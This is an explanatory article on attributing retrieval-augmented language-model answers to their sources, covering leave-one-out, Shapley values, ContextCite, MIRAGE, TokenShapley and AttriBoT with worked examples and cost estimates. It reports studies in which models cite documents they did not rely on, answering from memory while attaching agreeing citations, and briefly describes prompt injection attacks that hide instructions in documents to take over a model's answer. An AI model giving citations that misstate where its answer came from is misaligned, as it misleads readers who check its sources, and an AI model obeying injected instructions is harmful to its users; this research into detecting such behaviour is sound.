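# Output Logits as a Fast Signal for Attributing Language-Model Answers to Their Sources

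## What it means to attribute an answer to a source

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, it can draw only on what training has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Many question-answering systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The model then writes its answer, often with citations. A reader may want to know which of the documents led the model to write what it did, and finding this out is called source attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines a *source* as any part of the supplied text, from a whole document down to a single word, and a *statement* as any continuous stretch of the answer, usually one sentence.

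Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened. The system retrieves three documents and labels them AA, BB and CC. AA is a short history of the bridge and BB is an old newspaper feature, and both give 1932 as the opening year. CC is an unrelated ferry timetable. The model writes "It opened in 1932." A reader can confirm this against AA or BB, but it is much harder to tell whether the model took the year from AA, BB, both or neither. The same fact may have appeared in its training data.

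### How the model gets to "1932"

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that", and softmax converts them to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

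Only the differences between logits matter in this formula. Adding 5 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 1.2 means little without the other tokens' logits. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. The logit for "All" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "All" is about 1.35 times as likely.

The system then chooses a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits. The answer in the bridge example has five tokens, if the year counts as one: "It", "opened", "in", "1932" and the full stop. When the model computes the logits for the year, its input is the three documents, the question and the words "It opened in".

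The probability of the whole statement is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier part of the answer. If the five tokens had probabilities of 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the product would be about 0.49. Logarithms are easier to work with because they add instead of multiplying, and the log-probability of the sentence is about -0.72. The word "It" contributes -0.51 of that, because the model could have begun the sentence differently, while the year contributes only -0.02. A score for the whole sentence therefore mixes the probability of the fact with the probability of the wording, and in a short answer the wording can easily dominate.

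Probabilities also give a steadier measure than generated text. If the system samples its tokens, a second run may produce "The bridge opened in 1932" by chance, even with the same documents, and comparing the two texts would suggest that something had changed. Computing the probability of the *original* sentence under each condition avoids this problem.

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, and it yields logits at every position. While the model is writing an answer, it has to produce each token before it can compute the next. Once the answer exists, a single forward pass over the documents, the question and the answer gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use this in *Cited but Unused* to score every number in an answer at once.

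A backward pass works from a chosen output back to the inputs and computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change relative to a small change in each input. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives the example L = c(a + 2b), with a = 3, b = 1 and c = -2. The forward pass gives a + 2b = 5 and then L = -10. L changes by -2 for each unit of the sum, and the sum changes by 2 for each unit of b, so the gradient for b is -4. Here the gradient also correctly predicts that deleting b would raise L by 4, to -6, because L is a linear function of b. A language model is highly nonlinear, so gradients that describe small changes to the numbers encoding a document may not predict the effect of removing the document.

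### Support and influence

People use "attribution" for two relations between a source and a statement. A source *supports* a statement if its content backs the statement, whether or not the model used it. A source *influences* a statement if changing or removing the source changes the probability that the model produces the statement. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these corroborative and contributive attribution, respectively, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

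A source supports a statement if it contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. Judging this requires only the two texts, so, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the same sources would support the statement if a different model had produced it. Influence, however, depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to documents in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because one can delete a document and run the same model again.

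A document can influence a statement without supporting it, as happens when a model misreads its material. Suppose a document says that construction of a bridge began in 1928 and that the bridge opened in 1932, but the model writes that it opened in 1928. Nothing in the document supports that statement, so a search for support would find nothing. The document did influence the statement, though, and a search for influence would find the sentence about construction, which is the useful result for someone trying to find out what went wrong.

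Conversely, a document can support an answer that the model did not take from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin" and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached a document that happened to agree. They call the second case post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, and the citation is correct.

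Wallat and colleagues tested how often this happens with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for this kind of work, by copying a short phrase from its answer into another document and asking again. When the altered document was a relevant one that the model had not cited before, the model cited it in 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the citations that would have occurred without the planted words. They got 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about web pages. The two studies used different models and scored the answers differently. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the copied phrase reappeared. The subtraction does not explain the drop from 57%, because the amount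 to subtract is zero by design in this version of the test.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. This shows only that the citation followed surface wording, since the model may well have taken the name from the Ledger article both times.

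That possibility fits what van Dort and Heuss (2026) found inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They ran the model with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see whether this made the model more or less likely to start a citation. Matching names between the document and the question mattered a good deal, but the model's internal state at the answer word was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that the model may generate the citation through a separate process that runs while it writes the answer. The evidence comes from one model and short factual questions, but it is a reason not to treat a model's citations as a record of the sources it used.

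### Three conditions, and why one of them is different

Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, present a method called LoDIT and adopt a definition of faithful attribution that goes back to Wallat's group. It sets three conditions:

- *Context-relatedness:* every cited document is in the context, the material supplied to the model.
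- *Groundedness:* the content of the cited documents supports the statement.
- *Causal model-generation:* the model relied causally on the cited documents to produce the statement.

In the bridge example, a citation to a document DD would fail on context-relatedness because the system never supplied DD, and a citation to the ferry timetable would fail on groundedness. A reader can check both by reading the documents. A citation to AA passes both checks, but the reader cannot tell from AA whether the model relied on it.

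When a model misreads a document, this definition rules out faithfully attributing the resulting statement to that document, because the document does not support it. It is more convenient to separate influence from support, so from here on an attribution is faithful if it names the sources that influenced the statement, and whether they support it is a separate finding.

By contrast, to say that the model relied on AA is to say that, if AA had been different, the model would have been more or less likely to write "1932". A single run shows only what happened with AA unchanged, and looking inside the model does not remove this difficulty. Van Dort and Heuss argue that judging faithfulness requires examining the internals, but their own evidence comes from altering internal values and observing the effects. An internal value that nobody has altered may be a cause, but showing that it is one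 takes further argument or experiment.

Abbas and colleagues based their study on such a change. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, most often a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model reports the false value, it is using the passages, and if it repeats the original, it is using memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could decide came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those memory-based claims still had a citation.

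They also tried to catch the memory-based claims with an entailment classifier, a standard automatic check for support, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model that picks its citation to agree with its answer will pass any test of agreement. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, but the experiment is a slightly odd illustration of it because the edited passages contradicted the memory-based claims, and a better classifier should have detected the contradiction.

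For Qwen2.5-7B, the memory rate rose with the size of the edit, from 4.6% when a date was shifted by 2 to 5 years to 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the altered value and the one from memory, with a comment that the source looked wrong. The answer to "did the model use the document?" therefore depends on the change being tested, because deleting a document, editing one fact in it and swapping it for another document are different experiments that can give different results.

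The bridge example is further complicated because two documents contain the year. If we change 1932 to 1957 only in AA, the model may still write 1932 because BB contains it. That would not show that AA played no part in the original answer. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their test of faithfulness, under which the model should respond to a change in the cited fact either by writing something else or by reaching the same statement by another route, such as a different document or memory. Changing the year in both documents would help distinguish an answer drawn from the documents from one drawn from memory, but it would not show which document the model used.

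### What can be known before the answer appears

A reader who asks about a bridge expects an answer in seconds, with its sources attached. Removing AA, BB and CC in turn takes three more forward passes over the prompt, and real prompts are longer. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, each a possible source. Albarede and colleagues make low delay an explicit aim for this reason, and they object to methods that run the model both with and without the documents.

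The model, by contrast, already computes logits as it generates the answer. At each of the five steps of "It opened in 1932.", the logits include a score for the token "AA". The model is not about to write that token, but LoDIT treats its score as a sign of how much document AA contributed. Reading the score takes almost no extra computation. However, the score comes from a run that included every document, while the attribution claim is about what the model would have written without one of them. The practical questions are which evidence of influence a system can gather in the time available, and how far a score from the unaltered run can substitute for rerunning the model without the document.

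## Measuring influence by removing sources

The direct test of influence is ablation: take a source out of the prompt and see how much less likely the original statement becomes. One forward pass over the shortened prompt and the original answer gives the new probability. When one source goes at a time, the result is that source's leave-one-out score:

LOO(s) = log p(R | all sources) - log p(R | all sources except s)

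R is the statement, and both probabilities are also conditioned on the question and any part of the answer before R. A score of zero means that removing the source did not change the statement's probability, a score of 0.7 means that removing it roughly halved that probability, and a negative score means that removing it made the statement more likely.

### Two documents with the same date

Take rounder figures than before for "It opened in 1932." The ferry timetable CC never affects the result, so four cases cover everything:

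| Documents in the prompt | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA, BB and CC | -0.2 | 0.82 |
| BB and CC | -0.3 | 0.74 |
| AA and CC | -0.3 | 0.74 |
| CC only | -3.2 | 0.04 |

AA's leave-one-out score is -0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.1. BB's is also 0.1, and CC's is 0. But removing AA and BB together lowers the log-probability by 3.0. The individual scores understate how much the model relies on these two documents because, when one is removed, the model can still use the other.

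The score of 0.1 correctly reflects that the model would have been almost as likely to write the same sentence if AA had been missing and BB present. It does not measure how much AA's content contributed to the answer.

Retrieval makes this situation common because a search for a bridge, for example, returns documents that repeat the same facts about it. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in two sets of questions about long illustrated documents. One set, MMDocRAG, supplies 15 retrieved passages and images with each question. In 52% of the MMDocRAG questions examined, more than one of these items established the same needed fact. An AI model did the annotation, but two people rechecked a sample, and the model's errors were mostly failures to notice copies of a fact.

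They then hid evidence from four models, using questions from the other set that the models had answered correctly and whose input contained a copy of the needed fact. When they hid only the passages listed as official evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every known copy of the fact, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but the gap was at least 40 percentage points for all four.

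Hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show which copy the model used. In the bridge example, a model that took the year from AA and used BB only when AA was missing could produce exactly the same four numbers in the table as a model that drew on both equally.

Several newer methods still remove one source at a time but change what they compare. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's output with and without each sentence using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This detects shifts among tokens the model did not choose, but removing AA still changes little while BB remains. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information, samples four new answers, and checks how often the model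 still gives the answer that piece supports. It defines information as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, so neither AA nor BB would count as influential.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proved that every leave-one-out value can be estimated to a chosen accuracy with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the prompt, provided the output responds smoothly enough to partial masking. The estimates would need to be very accurate here, because an error of 0.1 is as large as the scores of AA and BB.

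### Sharing the credit

To see what AA can do, one also has to remove it when BB is absent. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, does this systematically. Start with no sources and add them one at a time, noting how much each raises the statement's log-probability when it arrives. Do this for every possible order and average:

φ(s) = average over all orders of [v(P and s) - v(P)]

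P is the set of sources that arrived before s, and v is the statement's log-probability when the prompt contains only the sources in brackets.

In half of the orders, AA comes before BB and raises the log-probability from -3.2 to -0.3, a gain of 2.9. In the other half, BB comes first and AA adds only 0.1. AA's score is the average, 1.5. BB also gets 1.5 and CC gets 0, so the scores add up to 3.0, the difference between having all the documents and having none. The scores always add up to this difference because the gains within each order do. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which the source comes last, where a duplicated source adds the least.

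A linear fit gives the same number. It assigns each source a weight and approximates the log-probability as a constant plus the weights of the sources present. If every combination of sources counts equally, the best weight for AA is 1.5, the average log-probability with AA (-0.25) minus the average without it (-1.75).

The fit is poor, however. It predicts log-probabilities of 0.5 with both documents, -1.0 with one and -2.5 with neither. Each prediction is off by 0.7, and the first is impossible because a log-probability can't be above zero. A sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either document is enough. The 1.5 is a reasonable share of the credit, but it is fifteen times too large as a forecast of the effect of removing AA alone.

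The two methods disagree for larger groups. Suppose three documents contain the year, and any one of them is enough to raise the log-probability from -3.2 to -0.2. Each document has a Shapley value of 1.0. Its linear weight is 0.75, because it raises the log-probability only when the other two are absent, which happens in a quarter of the combinations. With ten such documents, the Shapley value is 0.3 and the linear weight is below 0.006.

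Not every method shares credit between sources that repeat each other. RISE, a score from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), credits a source only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt does not provide. The paper's motivating example is a person who asks the way to a café, is told "left" by two people and "right" by a third, and turns left. The paper argues that a good explanation should mainly credit whoever said "left" first. But under its own theory exact duplicates each score zero, so neither person who said "left" gets any credit. Similarly, if AA and BB were word-for-word copies, RISE would find no influential document.

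The better convention depends on the reader's purpose. The leave-one-out score of 0.1 is the right number for deciding whether to drop AA alone. If the question is whether the answer came from the documents, the Shapley value of 1.5 is much less misleading, and the joint effect of 3.0 is better still. Removing several documents to shorten a prompt is a harder case, because two low leave-one-out scores could lead someone to discard both AA and BB despite their large joint effect. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two approaches for shortening prompts and found leave-one-out reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate and less robust.

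Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of sources, which means eight outputs for three documents and 1,024 for ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes them for each document and each output token, and acknowledges that this works only for a small number of documents. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual approximation, which averages each source's contribution over a random selection of the orders in which sources can be added.

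### ContextCite: a linear fit from random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite on the linear fit, and it also avoids running every combination. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source and delete those that come up tails.
3. Run the model over what remains, with the question and the original response, and record the probability p of the statement.
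4. Convert p to log(p / (1 - p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new coin tosses, 32 times or more.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted values from the list of sources present. The weights are the attribution scores.

The fourth step brings in a confusing piece of vocabulary. Statisticians call log(p / (1 - p)) the "logit" of p, and the ContextCite paper follows them. It is a different quantity from the raw score that a model gives a token, so "log-odds" is the safer name for it. For a single token t the two are related by

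log-odds(t) = z(t) - log Σ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over every token except t. In the earlier example from Jurafsky and Martin, the token "all" had a logit of 1.2, but its log-odds are about -0.23, because they take account of the other tokens.

ContextCite uses log-odds because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. In the bridge example, the log-odds are 1.5 with both documents, 1.05 with one and -3.2 with neither. An unpenalized fit over all combinations would give AA and BB about 2.3 each, so the split is still equal when measured in log-odds.

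The sixth step uses LASSO, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero. If only a few sources matter, LASSO can find them with far fewer runs than there are sources. In the Antarctica example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences about temperatures received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects, a case that a linear model handles well.

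To support the assumption of sparsity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For 95% of statements, there were at most 6 such sentences in question answering over Wikipedia articles and at most 11 in news summaries. But they removed the sentences one at a time, so the count would have missed a fact that appeared in several places. They name repeated information as a likely cause of failure. If a fact appears ten times, coin tosses remove every copy in about one round in a thousand, so 256 rounds would usually include none in which the statement became unlikely.

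#### How well it worked

They tested ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 removals on two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The examples, up to 1,000 from each of three datasets, covered questions on single Wikipedia articles, questions that required combining several documents, and news summaries. There were four rivals:

- leave-one-out;
- the average attention that the model pays to each source, attention being the weights with which it combines information from earlier tokens;
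- the size of the gradient at each source's tokens;
- the similarity in meaning between source and statement, as judged by a separate model.

The main test measured how far the statement's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five top-ranked sources. ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives with only 32 removals, and more removals improved it. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Exact leave-one-out picks the best single source to remove by construction, so ContextCite can only beat it when several sources are removed at once and their combined effect matters.

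Even that advantage depends on the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out, on the same three datasets. With Llama-3-8B, removing ContextCite's top three sources caused a larger fall than removing AttriBoT's on every dataset, while the reverse was true with Qwen3-8B. ContextCite was consistently better at predicting the effect of removing sources at random, which is close to what its linear model is fitted to do.

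A more telling test uses cases where the cause is known, such as prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides an instruction in a document to take control of the model's answer. On Llama-3-8B, one such attack succeeded in 91 of 100 trials, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks and 85% of a set produced by automatic search. In one of the misses, the model refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was removed, so ContextCite's attribution was probably correct.

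Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of linear model but weights the combinations so that the result estimates Shapley values. ContextCite's equal weighting was better at finding influential sources, especially with few removals. This is little evidence about which convention divides credit more fairly, because they measured only the effect of removing the top sources.

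#### Side effects of deletion

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The answer's probability may then fall partly because the third sentence has changed meaning, as well as because the second is missing. This is less of a problem when removing whole documents.

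Holding the earlier part of the answer fixed can also hide a source's influence. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source of the birth year will change the probability of the first sentence, but it may hardly change the probability of the second, because the model can still work out the age from the year in its own answer. ContextCite may therefore find no source for the age, even though the age depends on a birth year that came from the document.

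### MIRAGE: finding the tokens first

Most of the words in an answer would be the same with or without the documents. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that first finds the answer tokens that depend on the context and then traces each of those tokens back to particular words in the documents.

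The first stage runs the model over the same answer with all the documents and with none. At each answer token i it compares the two distributions over the vocabulary using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

m(i) = KL(P_with || P_without) = Σ P_with(v) log [P_with(v) / P_without(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that "1932" has a probability of 0.98 with the documents and 0.05 without them. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.98 × log(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.95), or about 2.84. For "opened", with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002.

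MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose divergence exceeds a threshold. One version sets the threshold using human-labeled examples. The other uses the mean of the answer's own scores plus one standard deviation. If the four tokens other than the year score close to zero, that threshold is about 1.7 and only "1932" exceeds it. Because this threshold is relative to the answer's own scores, tokens can exceed it even when the documents barely affected the answer.

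In the second stage, MIRAGE takes the token that the model would have preferred without the documents, say "1930", and calls it y*. It then puts the documents back and computes a gradient for every token c in them:

a(c) = || ∇_c [p(y) - p(y*)] ||

Here y is the token the model wrote, ∇_c is the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents c inside the model, and the double bars denote the gradient's length. A large value means that a small change to c would strongly affect how much likelier the model is to write "1932" than "1930". MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring context tokens or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

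MIRAGE removes the documents only once, all together, and uses gradients to distinguish them. This helps when documents repeat a fact. Removing them all exposes the answer's full dependence on the year, and the gradient may then be large at "1932" in both AA and BB. Qi and colleagues list the resulting double citations as a limitation, though they may be better for tracing influence. However, gradients may not predict the effect of deletion. Taking only a gradient's length also discards its direction, so a word that pushed the model away from "1932" can score as highly as one that pushed it towards "1932".

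#### Agreement with human annotators

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments on questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They kept only cases where the model reproduced the answer the annotators had seen, which left 1,144 test examples. Using the top 5% of context tokens, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time with the tuned threshold and 83.4% with the automatic one. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model reached 68.0%, or 84.2% after machine translation into English.

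These are good results for a method that needs no separate judge, but the annotators had assessed whether each document *supported* the answer. A perfect measure of influence would disagree with them whenever the model answered from memory and a document happened to support the answer. The 86.7% shows that the sources MIRAGE finds are usually plausible, but not whether the model used them.

The same problem affects one of Qi and colleagues' examples. Asked about library alarms, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. One document said that a code can stop an alarm that has already gone off. The model cited that document and the entailment judge also chose it, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favor because the document does not support the sentence. But the model may well have garbled that document, in which case the document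 influenced the sentence and MIRAGE missed it. Removing the document would have helped settle this, but they do not report doing so.

### TokenShapley: exact values for a simpler model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) targets single words such as names and years. Computing Shapley values for the language model itself is infeasible when every context token is a source, so Xiao and colleagues compute them for a nearest-neighbor vote instead. They store each context token with a numerical summary of the words before it. For a given answer token, they find the context positions with the most similar preceding words and let the tokens at those positions vote. Exact Shapley values for such a vote take little computation.

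They report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two benchmarks of token-level attribution. However, the values are exact for the vote, and the language model may not behave like it. The formula also can give positive credit only to context tokens identical to the answer token, so a document that spelled the year out as "nineteen thirty-two" could not receive any for "1932".

Trinh and colleagues tested four methods by removing the sources each ranked highest. Removing TokenShapley's usually had the least effect. On multi-document questions with Llama-3-8B, removing its top choice lowered the log-probability by 0.88, compared with 41.66 for ContextCite's. TokenShapley is good at finding where a word appears in the context. That helps in checking an answer, but it is closer to identifying support than influence.

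### When the model already knows the answer

A model can remember a fact from its training, so it may still give the same answer after the source is removed from the prompt. Trinh and colleagues trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked questions with six passages attached, three from the training texts and three that the models had not seen. After the training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, and the rankings of passages before and after agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also could not reliably distinguish the familiar passages from the new ones, with a best result of 52% where guessing gives 50%.

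They call such attributions unfaithful, because a passage that contains the answer should score highly whether or not the model already knows it. That is true if the score is meant to measure support. If it is meant to measure influence, the score should fall when the model already knows the answer, because the passage then makes less difference to the output. Their results do show that a low score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model would have answered correctly without it.

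Abbas and colleagues tested the same methods differently. They checked whether attribution scores could separate claims that followed the documents from claims that came from memory, as sorted by their experiment with altered dates. Their measure was the chance that a score correctly ranks a random pair, one claim of each type, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which they ran on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51.

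Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the documents, much as MIRAGE does in its first stage, worked better and averaged 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence gave about 0.7, because most words in a sentence carry no information about where the date came from.

Even the better score mostly reflects what the model had learned before it was given the documents. For 220 of the claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any documents, and for these claims the difference between having and not having the documents tends to be small. When Abbas and colleagues altered the value in the documents, the model followed the altered version in 191 of the 220 cases. Deleting the documents would have suggested that the model did not need them, but editing them showed that it used them in most of these cases.

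## Where the delay comes from and how far it can be cut

All of these methods run the model again after it has answered, so we can start comparing them by counting the extra runs. Leave-one-out takes one forward pass per source plus one over the full prompt. A system that saves the probabilities as the model writes can skip the full-prompt pass, which leaves 3 passes for the bridge question and 98 for the question about Antarctica.

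ContextCite takes 32 passes in either case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the fixed number with a known result about sparse regression: the number of random removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Going from 100 sentences to 200 would require about 15% more removals, as long as the answer still depended on the same few sentences. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each removal based on earlier results instead of at random, and report up to 30% fewer runs with equal or better attributions.

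Leave-one-out and ContextCite need no more passes for a ten-sentence answer than for a one-sentence answer, because every pass gives probabilities for all the answer's tokens. MIRAGE needs more passes for longer answers. Qi and colleagues put the number at two forward passes and one backward pass for each answer token that MIRAGE selects. One of the forward passes leaves out the documents and is very short, so MIRAGE is fast if "1932" is the only selected token. But Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, and their figures imply that a backward pass takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass. On a long answer with twenty selected tokens, MIRAGE would probably be slower than ContextCite.

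### The cost in operations

A pass over half the documents takes less computation than a pass over all of them, so it helps to count operations instead of passes. A forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which is small for prompts of a few thousand tokens but grows with the square of the length.

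For a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 100 sentences of 25 tokens each, one pass over the context takes 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2,500, or 4 × 10¹³, operations. Leave-one-out makes 100 passes over 99 sentences each, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. ContextCite's random removals keep half the sentences on average, so 32 passes take about 6.4 × 10¹⁴.

The table repeats the calculation for five documents of 150 tokens. The times are estimates for a single chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the peak rate of Nvidia's A100, which several of these studies used.

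| | 100 sentences of 25 tokens | 5 documents of 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the full context | 4 × 10¹³ (0.4 s) | 1.2 × 10¹³ (0.12 s) |
| Leave-one-out | 4 × 10¹⁵ (40 s) | 4.8 × 10¹³ (0.5 s) |
| 32 random half-context removals | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ (6.4 s) | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ (1.9 s) |
| Every combination of sources | out of reach | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ (1.9 s) |

With five documents, leave-one-out takes a quarter of the computation that ContextCite does. But there is little reason to approximate at this size, because five documents have only 32 combinations. Running each combination once takes the same computation as 32 random removals, about a dozen of which would repeat earlier ones. The full set gives exact Shapley values and would also reveal a pair of documents, like AA and BB, that can stand in for each other.

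Leave-one-out quickly needs much more computation as the prompt grows, because doubling the number of sentences doubles the number of passes and makes each pass about twice as long. *TracLLM* instead scores groups of passages, discards the weakest groups, splits the rest in half and repeats, so the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. The total number of tokens processed still grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, whereas with ordinary Shapley sampling it grows with the square of that length.

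Even this is slow on very long prompts. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM needs hundreds of seconds per answer on contexts of more than 10,000 words. By the estimate above, plain leave-one-out takes over four minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 11,000 words split into 100-word passages.

### Computation and waiting time

The times in the table apply when one chip runs every step in sequence. A reader's wait also depends on which steps can run at the same time.

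Writing an answer is slow because, for every new token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which an A100 reads in about 8 milliseconds. A 100-token answer therefore takes at least 0.8 seconds to write. Processing the 2,500-token context first adds only 0.4 seconds, although it involves 25 times as much arithmetic. Scoring a finished answer takes a single pass, which avoids the repeated reads.

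Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as needing 32 times as much computation as generating the response, which is too high in this example. The passes are half-length, so together they need about as much computation as 16 full ones. On one chip they would take 6.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for writing the answer. The passes are also independent, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, so they can all run at the same time. With 32 chips the wait would fall to about 0.2 seconds, though the total amount of computation would be the same.

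A system could start processing the shortened prompts before the answer exists. The documents and the question come before the answer in the prompt, so the model's calculations for them don't depend on the answer. Spare chips could do this work while the model writes, leaving only a brief scoring step at the end. However, the system would need enough memory to hold the intermediate results for every shortened prompt.

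All of this requires access to the probability a model assigns to a given text, which providers of closed models may not offer. TracLLM works around this by generating a new answer from each shortened prompt and comparing its wording with the original answer. Testing each removal then takes as long as generating an answer, and a change in wording can be mistaken for evidence that the removed text influenced the original answer.

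### AttriBoT: a cheaper leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make leave-one-out practical for large models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The simplest way to cut the delay is to reuse earlier computation. As the model reads a text, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. These depend only on the text up to that token. When leave-one-out removes sentence 60, the stored keys and values for sentences 1 to 59 are still correct, so the model has to process only what follows. Averaged over all the sentences, this halves the arithmetic, but it made leave-one-out only about 1.6 times faster. The scores were the same apart from rounding errors. ContextCite would gain almost nothing from this, because its random removals usually delete one of the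 first few sentences.

AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the highest scores, joins them into a shorter context, and runs leave-one-out on the sentences there. If the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs and AttriBoT keeps two, it makes ten passes over 90 sentences and then 20 passes over 19, which takes about an eighth of the arithmetic of the full procedure.

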